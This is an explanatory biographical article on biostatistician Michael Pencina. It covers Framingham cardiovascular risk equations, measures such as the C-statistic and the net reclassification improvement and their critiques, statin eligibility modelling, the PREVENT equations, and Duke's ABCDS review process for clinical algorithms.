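# Michael Pencina: from biostatistics to the governance of health AI

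## Who is Michael Pencina, and how did he come to study risk prediction?

Michael Pencina is a biostatistician best known for methods of judging the formulas that doctors use to predict disease. Early in his career, in Boston, he helped write equations that estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke. He later became the first chief data scientist of Duke Health, Duke University's hospital system in North Carolina, and co-founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US body that drafts practices for responsible artificial intelligence in medicine. Since autumn 2025 he has been chief AI scientist at UnitedHealth Group, the American health insurance and services company.

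Duke University's *Michael J Pencina* and Duke AI Health's *Leadership Update* (2025) together give this outline of his career:

- Before 2003: master's degrees in actuarial mathematics and in business culture, University of Warsaw
- 2003: PhD in mathematics and statistics, Boston University
- Before 2013: associate professor of biostatistics at Boston University and the Framingham Heart Study; director of statistical consulting at the Harvard Clinical Research Institute
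- 2013: joins the Duke faculty, where he later becomes vice dean for data science and chief data scientist
- 30 September 2025: steps down from those two posts to join UnitedHealth Group

According to his Duke University profile, Pencina has more than 400 publications, which have been cited over 150,000 times. The profile is undated but lists papers up to March 2026.

Actuarial mathematics deals with the probability that an insured person will die or fall ill within a given time. A doctor deciding whether to treat a healthy patient for high cholesterol needs a similar probability, so Pencina's training in Warsaw was relevant to medicine. His link to heart disease came through his doctoral adviser, whom the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael J. Pencina* lists as Ralph D'Agostino Sr. D'Agostino directed data analysis and statistics at the Framingham Heart Study from 1985 to 2015, according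 to Boston University School of Public Health's *In memoriam* (2023). Pencina was teaching before he had his doctorate, and Duke University lists a statistics course at Boston University's dental school in 2002. By 2009 he was teaching statistical methods for epidemiology.

### The Framingham Heart Study

In the 1940s doctors usually treated heart disease only after it had developed, and most regarded high blood pressure as an inevitable part of growing old. The Public Health Service started the Framingham study in 1948 to find the causes of heart disease, according to *The Framingham Heart Study* (2025), a history by the US National Institutes of Health. It chose Framingham, Massachusetts, partly because the town was big enough to supply the participants it needed and small enough for researchers to keep track of them. The study recruited 5,209 men and women aged 30 to 62, according to *Framingham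 Heart Study (FHS)*, a page from NHLBI, the federal heart institute that now runs the study jointly with Boston University. The American Heart Association's *Framingham* (2018) reports that about two-thirds of the town's adults took part and agreed to come back every two years for examinations, laboratory tests and questionnaires. In 1971 the study enrolled 5,124 of the participants' adult children and the children's spouses, and in 2002 it began enrolling grandchildren.

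Such a study is useful for prediction because it gives researchers each participant's readings from before any illness and a record of what followed. By 1961 the Framingham researchers could report that high blood pressure and high cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease, and they popularised the term "risk factor". In 1998 Framingham researchers published an equation for a person's ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, in an article that NIH ranks as the most cited in the study's history.

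The original Framingham participants were mostly white, and all came from one town. The study didn't enroll its first minority cohort, of 507 people, until 1994. An equation fitted to Framingham data may therefore work less well for people in other places or times.

### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

A risk prediction model is a formula that turns a person's measurements into a probability of a future event. A toy model might give a 50-year-old man a 6% chance of a heart attack within ten years, or 12% if he smokes. One patient's outcome cannot prove that probability wrong, because he either has a heart attack or does not. Statisticians therefore judge the model on groups, mainly by two properties.

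Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to people who later have the event than to those who do not. Suppose a model gave five people risks of 30%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5%, and the first and third later had heart attacks. The model discriminates fairly well because those two rank near the top, although one person who did not have a heart attack ranks between them.

The usual score for this is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who does not. In the example there are six ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. The patient at 30% outranks all three healthy people, and the patient at 12% outranks two of them, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. A coin toss would score 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true positive rate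 against the false positive rate at every possible risk threshold. *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) explains that this area equals the C-statistic for events that either happen or do not.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event rates. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 men, about 20 of them should have the event. If only 12 do, the model overestimates their risk.

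A model can do well on one property and badly on the other. Halving all five risks in the example, to 15%, 10%, 6%, 4% and 2.5%, doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.83. But at least one of the two sets of risks must be wrong, which matters a good deal to a doctor who starts treatment above a fixed level of risk. In a review, Steyerberg, Vickers, Pencina and colleagues therefore list the C-statistic and tests of calibration as separate traditional measures of performance.

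### The first papers with D'Agostino

Pencina wrote his doctoral thesis on the C-statistic, and he and D'Agostino published work under the same title, *Overall C as a measure of discrimination in survival analysis* (2004), in *Statistics in Medicine*, a journal that D'Agostino edited at the time. The paper addresses a difficulty that the five-person example leaves out. In a long study, people have heart attacks at different times, and some move away or die of something else before anyone can learn whether they would have had one. Statisticians call such records survival data.

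The biostatistician Frank Harrell had already proposed a version of the C-statistic for such data, which uses only pairs of people whose order is known. If a woman had a stroke in year four and a man was still well in year ten, a good model should have given her the higher risk. But if the man dropped out in year two, nobody can say which of them would have had a stroke first, so the index excludes the pair. Harrell's index is the share of usable pairs that the model ranks correctly.

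Pencina and D'Agostino treated this index as a property of a model in a whole population, which any one study can only estimate. They then related it to a modified form of Kendall's tau, an older measure of how far two rankings agree. With no ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a C of 0.76 corresponds to a tau of 0.52. This connection helped them construct a confidence interval, a range that shows how far an estimate from a limited sample may be off. They used simulations to check how wide the intervals were and how often they contained the true value, then applied the method to a Framingham model. The paper mainly interests statisticians, but a good part of Pencina's later reputation comes from work on the same question of how to score a model.

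His next well-known Framingham paper, *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (D'Agostino, Vasan, Pencina and colleagues, 2008), gave doctors a single formula for predicting cardiovascular disease. Until then they had separate formulas for coronary disease, stroke and other conditions, although these share much the same risk factors. The study followed 8,491 Framingham participants aged 30 to 74, all initially free of cardiovascular disease, for up to 12 years. During that time 1,174 had a first cardiovascular event (718 of the 3,969 men and 456 of the 4,522 women). These events ranged from fatal heart attacks and strokes to angina, heart failure and narrowed arteries in the legs. The predictors were age, total and HDL ("good") cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, treatment for high blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. A second version uses body mass index instead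 of cholesterol, so it needs no laboratory tests.

The C-statistic was 0.763 for men and 0.793 for women, and calibration was good. An earlier Framingham formula scored 0.756 and 0.778 on the same task, according to Health Imaging's *Circulation*, so the new one improved the C-statistic only slightly, by 0.007 for men and 0.015 for women. The paper also reported a statistically significant gain on the net reclassification improvement. Pencina helped devise this measure, which tracks how far a new model moves people into more appropriate risk categories.

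### A worked example

The 2008 equation is public, and anyone with a calculator can follow it. MSD Manuals' *Framingham 10-year risk of general cardiovascular disease in men (2008 paper)* gives its form, and Virtua's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)* has the full set of coefficients. For a man who takes no blood pressure medicine, it runs as follows, with "ln" for the natural logarithm:

score = 3.06117 × ln(age) + 1.12370 × ln(total cholesterol) − 0.93263 × ln(HDL cholesterol) + 1.93303 × ln(systolic blood pressure) + 0.65451 if he smokes + 0.57367 if he has diabetes − 23.9802

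risk = 1 − 0.88936^(e^score)

The figure 0.88936 is roughly the chance that a man with average measurements goes ten years without an event. His score is zero, and e^0 is 1, so his risk is 1 − 0.88936, or about 11%. A higher score raises the exponent and therefore the risk.

A 55-year-old man has total cholesterol of 220, HDL cholesterol of 45 and systolic blood pressure of 140, and he neither smokes nor has diabetes. His four terms are 12.267, 6.061, −3.550 and 9.552, which add up to 24.330. Subtracting 23.980 leaves a score of 0.350. The exponent is e^0.350, or 1.419, and 0.88936 to that power is 0.847. His ten-year risk is 1 − 0.847, or 15.3%.

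If the same man smoked and nothing else changed, his score would rise by 0.65451 to 1.004, the exponent would be 2.730, and his risk would be 27.4%. Smoking multiplies the exponent by 1.92. This is the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in smokers and non-smokers who are still free of disease. The ten-year probability rises a little less, by a factor of about 1.8, because each man counts only once, at his first event. The calculation compares a smoker with an otherwise identical non-smoker. It does not give the risk of a smoker who quits, because the equation has no term for having quit.

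Age counts for more than any other factor in the calculation. If the same smoker had the same readings at 35 instead of 55, his ten-year risk would be only 7.7%.

### Why ten years is too short for the young

That 7.7% is easy to misread because the equation stops at 45, before the ages at which most heart attacks happen, while the young smoker's poor readings can do damage for several decades. Multiplying by three would not correct for this, because risk climbs with age. *Risk of incident cardiovascular diseases at national and subnational levels in Iran*, which applied Framingham models to Iranian survey data, shows how far ten-year and thirty-year predictions can differ. For women aged 30 to 34, the average predicted risk was 1.9% over ten years and 10.8% over thirty, and for men of that age it was 5.6% and 15%. The uncertainty ranges are wide and these are model outputs rather than counted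 heart attacks, but for the women the thirty-year figure is more than five times the ten-year figure.

*Predicting the 30-year risk of cardiovascular disease* (Pencina, D'Agostino, Larson and colleagues, 2009) presents a model for this longer period. The model was based on 4,506 people from the second Framingham generation, aged 20 to 59, who were free of cardiovascular disease and cancer when researchers examined them between 1971 and 1974. Unlike the 2008 equation, it counted only "hard" events (coronary death, heart attack and stroke), so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

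Deaths from other causes hardly matter when predicting risk over a short period, but they do over 30 years. Someone who dies of cancer at 60 cannot have a heart attack at 65, and a method that treats such a person as lost from view will overestimate the risk of heart disease. The team therefore modified the standard survival model to allow for deaths from other causes. With that adjustment, 18.3% of the men and 7.6% of the women had a hard event within 30 years. The model's C-statistic was 0.803 in cross-validation, which tests a model on people whose data were not used to fit it. Calibration was also good, since about nine times in ten chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one they found. The team also tried several ways of deriving 30-year risks from ten-year formulas, but the predictions were inadequate.

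Body mass index predicted 30-year risk when the researchers used only the first examination, but not when they updated the other risk factors over the years. That would make sense if excess weight does much of its harm through later effects on blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

*Validation of the 30-Year Framingham Risk Score in a German Population-Based Cohort* (2022) tested the model outside Framingham, on 3,110 people in southern Germany, half of whom had at least 29.5 years of follow-up. The model ranked their risk adequately, with an AUC of 0.784 for women and 0.749 for men, but it overestimated that risk. The discordance between predicted and actual risk was 45.4% for women and 37.3% for men, and adjusting the formula reduced these only to 37.6% and 28.6%. The ranking therefore transferred from Massachusetts to Germany much better than the percentages, which are what doctors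 tell patients.

American practice has since moved to other formulas. According to MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, the 2026 US cholesterol guideline sets its risk thresholds with a newer set of equations called PREVENT, though nobody has yet tested the best thresholds for treatment prospectively. PREVENT can also estimate risk over 30 years. Pencina co-wrote a November 2025 paper, listed on Boston University's page *Michael J Pencina, PhD*, that converts those 30-year risks into percentiles by age and sex, so that a 35-year-old woman can compare her risk with that of other women her age.

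## What is the net reclassification improvement, and has it held up?

The net reclassification improvement (NRI) is a score used to judge whether adding a measurement, such as a new blood test, improves a risk prediction model. Pencina proposed it with D'Agostino and two other colleagues in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (2008). Medical researchers quickly adopted it, but other statisticians soon found that markers with no predictive value could score well on it. Pencina has since revised his advice on which versions to use.

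### Why a useful marker barely moves the AUC

In the 2000s, researchers proposed many new markers for heart disease, including C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. They usually tested a marker by adding it to a model that already contained the standard risk factors and seeing how much the AUC rose. It rarely rose much. Pencina and colleagues cite a study in which a score built from several biomarkers raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77.

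A reasonably good model already ranks most pairs of people correctly. A new marker needs a very strong association with the disease to correct many of the rest, and none of the candidates had one nearly that strong. Some researchers concluded that doctors would have to wait for better markers, while others wanted a better measure.

One alternative was to count how many people changed risk category. When another team added C-reactive protein and a parent's history of heart attack to a model for women, the AUC rose only from 0.805 to 0.808, but about 30% of the women changed category. Pencina and his co-authors objected that changing category proves little by itself. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the 10–20% category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them later have a heart attack. The 25% rate fits the new category, but the other 75 people would have been better left in the old one.

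### Counting moves in the right direction

Their answer was to count the moves separately for people who later had the event and people who did not:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] − [P(up | no event) − P(down | no event)]

Here P(up | event) is the share of people with events whom the new model puts in a higher risk category than the old one did. Upward moves are correct for people with events, and downward moves are correct for everyone else. Each bracket ranges from −1 to +1, so the NRI ranges from −2 to +2.

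The paper's worked example adds HDL cholesterol to a model of coronary heart disease. It uses 3,264 people from the second Framingham generation, 183 of whom had a first coronary event within ten years. The risk categories, taken from an American cholesterol guideline, were below 6%, 6–20% and above 20%. Adding HDL moved people across the two cut-offs as follows:

| Move | 183 people with events | 3,081 people without |
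|---|---|---|
| Up across 6% | 15 | 142 |
| Down across 6% | 4 | 149 |
| Up across 20% | 14 | 31 |
| Down across 20% | 3 | 26 |

One person without an event dropped below both risk cutoffs and so appears twice. Among people with events, 29 moved up and 7 moved down, a net gain of 22/183, or 0.120. Among people without events, 173 moved up and 174 moved down, a net gain of 1/3,081, or almost zero. The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001).

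The AUC, by contrast, rose from 0.762 to 0.774, with a p-value of 0.092, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time if HDL added nothing. Yet each standard deviation of extra HDL went with a 35% lower rate of heart disease events in these data, and doctors already used HDL in risk models. In this example, the NRI detected a real predictor that the AUC test missed.

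Classification improved for a net 23 of the 3,264 people (0.7%), 22 with events and one without. The NRI of 0.121 is much larger because it gives the small group with events as much weight as the large group without, so it does not mean that 12% of people got a better classification.

The same paper introduced the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), which needs no categories. A good model gives people with events a higher average risk than people without, and the IDI is the amount by which that gap grows:

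IDI = (average risk with events − average risk without)<sub>new</sub> − (average risk with events − average risk without)<sub>old</sub>

Adding HDL raised the average predicted risk of people who had events from 12.0% to 12.8% and lowered that of the others from 5.70% to 5.66%. The unrounded figures give an IDI of 0.009, which was statistically significant but small, as acknowledged in the paper.

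Pencina and his co-authors warned that the NRI depends on a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of categories and might be of little use where no established cut-offs exist. They also said that neither measure checks calibration, which researchers must examine separately, and that the AUC should remain the first criterion. In their example, they fitted and scored both models on the same 3,264 people, which tends to make a model with more predictors look better than it is.

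### A version without categories

Many diseases have no agreed risk categories, so Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg (2011) proposed a category-free or "continuous" NRI in *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers*. It counts any rise in predicted risk as a move up and any fall as a move down. They called this version more objective and easier to compare across studies. They also adapted the NRI to survival data and showed how to weight different errors by their consequences.

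Dropping the categories removed the arbitrary cut-offs, but also the link to treatment decisions. A rise in predicted risk from 5.0% to 5.1% now counted as much as a rise from 5% to 25%, although only the second is likely to change what a doctor does.

### Useless markers with good scores

Janes, Li and Pepe (2014), in *Net risk reclassification p values*, tested how often the NRI indicates an improvement when there is none. They started with a dataset of 10,000 people, 10.2% of whom had the event, and four biomarkers with no predictive ability. They repeatedly drew 420 people at random, fitted models with and without the biomarkers, and calculated the NRI and its p-value. A sound test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The NRI gave one 63.0% of the time when they evaluated the models on the people used to fit them, and between 18.8% and 34.4% of the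 time on new samples of 420 or 840. The likelihood ratio test, an older check on whether a predictor belongs in a model, gave false positives at the expected rate of about 5%, and the change in AUC rarely gave them. They called for an end to NRI p-values in scientific papers.

The failures on fresh samples are more serious. Statisticians expect a model to look too good on the data that produced it, and the standard remedy is to test it on other people. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) found in *Net Reclassification Index* that a bigger test sample does not solve the problem. They fitted models to 419 people and tested them on the remaining 9,581 in their dataset. Adding four useless markers lowered the AUC by 0.012, as it should have, since the markers contributed only noise. But the category-free NRI was 0.129 and a two-category NRI was 0.023, both highly significant improvements. Over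 100 repetitions, the AUC never wrongly showed a significant improvement, while the category-free NRI did so 62% of the time and the two-category NRI 82% of the time.

This may happen because adding the useless markers raised the fitted coefficient on each person's baseline risk score from 2.03 to 2.09. The larger coefficient makes people with high baseline scores slightly more likely to move up than people with low scores. People with high scores also have more events, so the NRI counts these moves as successes even though the markers add no information.

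Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, proved for a theoretical case that an incorrect model containing an uninformative marker can have a positive NRI. In an earlier version of the work, Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) linked the problem to the NRI not being a "proper" score. With a proper score, no model can do better on average than the one that gives the true probabilities. The statisticians Jørgen Hilden and Thomas Gerds had made this point in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*. In their simulations, even the model that generated the data could be "improved" on both the NRI and the IDI without any new measurement.

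A small invented example shows the effect. Of 200 people, 100 have a true risk of 20% and 100 have a true risk of 40%, so 20 of the first group and 40 of the second have heart attacks. The correct model gives everyone their true risk. A faulty model exaggerates the difference, giving the first group 10% and the second 50%. Switching from the correct model to the faulty one moves everyone in the second group up and everyone in the first group down. Among the 60 people with heart attacks, 40 move up and 20 move down. Among the other 140, 60 move up and 80 move down. The category-free NRI is 20/60 + 20/140, or 0.476, in favour of the faulty model. The IDI is 0.048, also in favour of the faulty model. The AUC is the same for both models because they rank people in the same order.

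### The reply about calibration

Maarten Leening, Pencina and others answered that researchers should apply the NRI and IDI only to calibrated models. Enserro and Miller (2025) report in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* that Leening's group argued Hilden and Gerds's example did not apply, because the standard method of fitting a model automatically makes its average predicted risk match the average outcome. They also report that Hilden and Gerds doubted recalibration would fix every problem.

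The invented example shows that matching the average is not enough. Both models predict an average risk of 30%, and 30% of the people have heart attacks, but the faulty model is wrong at each level of risk and its two errors cancel. The reply therefore works only if calibration holds separately for low-risk and high-risk people, which is harder to achieve and harder to check in a small study.

According to Cook's *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (2018), Leening's group also suggested recalibrating the models in a new population before measuring what a marker adds. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether the marker carries information. But a doctor choosing between two finished models needs to know how accurate their predicted risks are without recalibration, because those are the figures patients will receive. Cook therefore treats calibration as an essential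 part of that comparison.

Critics also objected to adding the two halves of the NRI together. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 will have an event. A new marker moves a net 10 of the 50 above the treatment threshold, which adds 0.20, and a net 95 of the other 950, which subtracts 0.10. The resulting NRI of 0.10 looks good, but the marker leads to 95 more needless treatments and 10 more useful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the treatment. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, recommended summary measures, including net benefit, that weigh the two kinds of error according to the situation.

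### Net benefit and the NRI at the event rate

Net benefit starts from the risk at which a doctor would begin treatment. A doctor who treats everyone above 20% is willing, at that borderline, to treat four people who would have stayed well for each one who would not. One needless treatment must therefore cost a quarter of what one useful treatment gains. In general, at a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of people

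In the HDL example, the new model produced 11 more true positives and 5 more false positives at the 20% cut-off. The gain in net benefit is (11 − 5 × 0.25)/3,264, or 0.0030, which is equivalent to finding three more future patients per 1,000 people with no extra false alarms. At the 6% cut-off, the new model produced 11 more true positives and 7 fewer false positives, a gain of 0.0035.

Dividing net benefit by the event rate, p, gives standardized net benefit, which has a maximum of 1. Written in terms of sensitivity (the share of people with events whom the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of people without events whom it flags), it is:

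standardized net benefit = sensitivity − false positive rate × (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t)

When the threshold t equals the event rate p, the two fractions cancel and standardized net benefit is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. With a single threshold, the first bracket of the NRI is the change in sensitivity and the second is the change in the false positive rate, so the two-category NRI at the event rate equals the change in standardized net benefit. Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino (2016) set out this connection, along with links to several older measures, in *Net reclassification index at event rate*.

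This version also avoids the problem in the invented example. If the event rate is p, flagging a person whose true risk is r changes sensitivity minus the false positive rate, on average, in proportion to r/p − (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is positive only when r is greater than p. The best rule is therefore to flag only the people whose true risk exceeds the event rate, and to flag all of them. A correct model does this, so no faulty model using the same information can beat it on average. In the example, the event rate is 30%, and the correct model and the exaggerating one both flag only the 40% group, so the NRI at the event rate is zero.

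Steyerberg, Vedder and colleagues (2014), in *Graphical assessment of incremental value of novel markers in prediction models*, reanalysed the HDL data and gave the ten-year event rate as 5.6%, close to the 6% cut-off. At that cut-off the NRI is 11/183 + 7/3,081, which is about 0.062, or about half the published 0.121. The published figure was larger mainly because it added the improvement at the 20% cut-off, 0.058, to the improvement at 6%. A study with more cut-offs can report a larger NRI for the same marker, so two published values are hard to compare unless they use the same categories.

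The event rate is a mathematically convenient threshold, but it may have nothing to do with treatment. In Cook's example, the Women's Health Study, the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%. A cut-off at that level would label 28% of the women high-risk, although the recommendations at the time set the threshold for statins at 7.5%. Treating at 7.5% implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating at 3% implies a ratio of about 32, which nobody had chosen on medical grounds.

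Whichever threshold researchers choose, they also need to measure how uncertain the estimate is. The 2008 paper gave a simple formula for testing statistical significance that assumes a bell-shaped distribution. Enserro and Miller found in simulations that confidence intervals based on that assumption were reliable only for strong markers. They recommend the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data.

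### The 2026 heart association statement

In February 2026 the American Heart Association published *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026), with Pencina among its twelve authors. It keeps the NRI but recommends that researchers report the categorical form at a threshold that matters for treatment, or at the event rate if no such threshold exists, and give results separately for people with and without events. It also states, "Continuous NRI is not a useful statistic to judge clinical utility," because this category-free form merely reflects how strongly a marker is associated with the disease. In 2011 Pencina had recommended the continuous form as more objective, so here he accepts much of the critics' case.

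The statement also uses as a benchmark a CT scan that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. The scan raises the C-statistic by about 0.09 and gives a categorical NRI of about 0.20, mostly from people who go on to have events. Few other markers do as well. A good score is only a first step, and Khan and colleagues ask researchers to test models on outside populations and to plot net benefit across a range of thresholds. Prediction and treatment also need separate evidence. HDL, for example, helps predict heart disease, but raising it has not improved patients' outcomes.

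The statement gives the range of the categorical NRI as −1 to +1, which is correct for each component but not for their sum. This error could encourage the old misreading of the NRI as a percentage.

Other statisticians would leave the NRI out of the standard set of results. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 measures and named four essentials: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the event. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Its authors include Steyerberg, who wrote the 2011 and 2016 papers with Pencina, and Kathleen Kerr, who wrote the 2013 critique with Pepe.

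Van Calster and colleagues' reasoning counts against even the event-rate version of the NRI as a guide to treatment. They argue that giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight is almost never right in medicine, and that it amounts to using the event rate as the threshold. In their data on women with ovarian tumours, 49% of the tumours were malignant, so an NRI at the event rate would assess the model at a threshold of 49%, where missing a cancer and operating too extensively on a benign tumour count almost equally. But surgeons often choose the more extensive operation once the risk of cancer reaches 10%, because missing a cancer is much worse. The guidance mainly concerns testing a single model, whereas the heart association was asking what a new marker adds to an old one, so the two documents only partly conflict. Where a treatment threshold is known, though, net benefit is the better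 choice, because it uses the same counts as a two-category NRI and also takes account of the harm of overtreatment.

The continuous form is still used. In August 2026, six months after the heart association's statement, *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) reported it for a new model based on heart scans. Compared with the PREVENT equation for cardiovascular disease, the model's ten-year NRI was 0.933 when the researchers accounted for length of follow-up in labelling outcomes, and 0.073 when they did not.

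## What did he do at Duke, and where did he go next?

Pencina moved to Duke in 2013 and until 2018 ran biostatistics at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which carries out clinical trials and other medical studies. As vice dean for data science, he was responsible for the medical school's quantitative work in teaching and research and, for a time, for information technology. In 2021 he also became director of Duke AI Health, a programme launched the year before. The appointment was part of a restructuring to align staff and resources across the university and its hospitals, according to Duke AI Health's *Vice Dean for Data Science Michael Pencina, PhD, takes the role*.

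In August 2023 he became Duke Health's first chief data scientist. Duke's leaders created the post to give the medical school and the hospitals a single AI and data strategy, as Duke Health's *Pencina Named Chief Data Scientist* explains. He reported to the dean and to the hospital system's chief digital and chief medical officers. His job included helping Duke use its new partnerships with Microsoft and nference, a health data company. Pencina told the student newspaper that he wanted Duke Health "to be synonymous with trustworthy health AI" and wanted other organisations to come to it for guidance on algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health aims to become leader in ‘trustworthy’ AI*.

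### Who should take a statin?

Soon after arriving at Duke, Pencina studied the effects of making a risk formula national policy. In November 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced the US guidelines on statins, the main drugs for lowering cholesterol. For most healthy people, the old guidelines had based the decision to prescribe a statin on both the level of LDL ("bad") cholesterol and the ten-year risk of coronary disease. The new ones recommended a statin for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%, provided their LDL was 70 mg/dl or more. Doctors would calculate that risk with a new set of formulas, the pooled cohort equations.

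In *Application of New Cholesterol Guidelines to a Population-Based Sample*, Pencina, Navar-Boggan and colleagues (2014) applied both sets of guidelines to 3,773 people aged 40 to 75 from a national health survey, then scaled the results up to 115.4 million Americans. Under the new guidelines, the number taking or eligible for statins rose from 43.2 million (37.5%) to 56.0 million (48.6%). About 14.4 million people became eligible and 1.6 million lost eligibility. Of the net increase of 12.8 million, 8.2 million came from the rules on predicted risk, and the rest were people who had diabetes or already had cardiovascular disease.

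Most of the change was among older people. For adults aged 60 to 75 without cardiovascular disease, the share taking or eligible for statins rose from 47.8% to 77.3%, while for those aged 40 to 59 it rose only from 27.0% to 29.7%. The newly eligible had a median LDL of 105 mg/dl, below the median of 118 for the whole age range, but were typically old enough to be at high risk.

The new equations also shifted eligibility towards older people, even when the threshold stayed the same. The team compared them with the Framingham calculator from the old guidelines, looking at untreated people without diabetes, cardiovascular disease or very high LDL. With the new equations, the share of the older group at or above 7.5% risk rose from 39.1% to 66.4%, while the share of the younger group fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

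The researchers used the 2008 Framingham equation to estimate how many of the newly eligible would benefit. They reported the two halves of the NRI separately. Sensitivity rose by 16.8 percentage points and specificity fell by 9.2. They expected 11.4 million of the 103.5 million adults without cardiovascular disease to develop it within ten years. The new guidelines made a net 10.4 million of those adults eligible, and the percentages imply that about 1.9 million of them would have a cardiovascular event and 8.5 million would not. If statins cut risk by a quarter, treating all 10.4 million for ten years would prevent about 475,000 events, or one for every 22 people treated.

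That means about 4.5 people would be treated unnecessarily for each person who would have had an event. A 7.5% threshold allows about 12, so the expansion looks worthwhile by that standard. But the 2008 equation also counts angina and heart failure, which the guidelines' risk estimate leaves out, so the comparison makes the new rules look better than they should. The calculation also assumes that everyone eligible takes the drug, whereas under the old guidelines as many as 18 million eligible people reported no treatment.

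### What PREVENT changed

The pooled cohort equations are based on data from 24,626 people in five long-running studies. Since then, smoking has become less common, cholesterol levels have fallen and more people take blood pressure drugs, so the equations can overestimate risk. In one analysis of 37,311 people, the predicted risk for those with moderate or severe obesity was 1.36 times the observed rate. At that ratio, a predicted risk of 7.5% would correspond to a true risk of about 5.5%.

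The American Heart Association therefore commissioned a replacement, PREVENT. Pencina was the third of fifteen authors of the statement explaining it, Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*. The main differences are:

| | Pooled cohort equations (2013) | PREVENT (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Events predicted | Heart attack, coronary death and stroke | The same, plus heart failure |
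| Ages | 40 to 79 | 30 to 79 |
| Period | 10 years | 10 and 30 years |
| Kidney function | Not included | Included |
| Race | Separate equations for Black and white adults | Not included |

PREVENT also allows for deaths from other causes, as Pencina's 30-year Framingham model had done. Doctors can add a measure of long-term blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage or an index of deprivation in the patient's zip code. The working group considered machine learning but chose regression, the older statistical method, because it predicts just as well from a few familiar risk factors and shows how much each one contributes. It left out genetic scores because they add little to prediction in middle-aged and older adults, and heart scans because doctors do not routinely scan healthy people.

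Before building the equations, the group decided to leave out race. They argued that race is a poor proxy for people's living conditions, and that including it could lead doctors to treat it as a biological cause of disease. But Black Americans have higher rates of cardiovascular disease. If the other predictors do not fully account for the difference, an equation without race will underestimate Black patients' risk, and some who need treatment will fall below the threshold for it. The deprivation index may capture part of the difference, but researchers still have to check calibration separately in each racial group.

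### How ABCDS Oversight reviews an algorithm

Pencina led the creation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, Duke's programme for checking such tools, which began managing models in January 2021. In *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), with Pencina as last author, describe the problem it was meant to solve: hospitals were adopting prediction models without clearly understanding their effects on care, and often had no plan for detecting safety problems later.

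Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* requires every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke Health to be registered, whether Duke builds it or buys it. The requirement covers machine learning and other statistical models, rules that clinicians have agreed among themselves, and tools that follow published guidelines. Even a simple scoring formula must therefore be registered.

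A committee makes the decisions, with help from three subcommittees. Pencina co-chaired it with Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer. Its members include specialists in nursing, surgery and health equity, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. A university lawyer and the head of the board that reviews human-subjects research co-chair the regulatory subcommittee. The reviewers consider whether a tool is accurate, safe, usable and free of bias, and whether it keeps working over time.

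A tool goes through four stages, which Duke Health now labels design, selection and development; testing; demonstration; and deployment. Checkpoints separate the stages, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, compares them to regulatory stop points. PREVENT can illustrate the process because Duke researchers have tested it on Duke patients. Their study was separate from ABCDS review, so the later steps below are hypothetical.

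At the development stage, a tool's sponsors show how well it would have worked on past patients. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a 2026 review that uses the ABCDS stages, lists measures of clinical performance and validation within or outside the original data. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026), including Pencina and the ABCDS director, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, provided this kind of evidence for PREVENT in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*. They used the Duke records of 127,151 people with complete data and 406,230 with some data missing, as is common in practice. PREVENT discriminated well in both groups but modestly underestimated risk, and adjusting it to Duke's patients improved calibration only slightly. Calibration was worse in disadvantaged groups, according to AJMC (2026), a health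 care news outlet. The researchers advised hospitals to check each group and consider adjusting the equations before using them to decide treatment.

In the second stage, often called silent evaluation, the tool runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not act on its results. For PREVENT, this would show whether blood pressure and cholesterol readings reach the software in time and how often it has to fill in missing ones. A study of old records can miss these problems because researchers have already cleaned and assembled the data.

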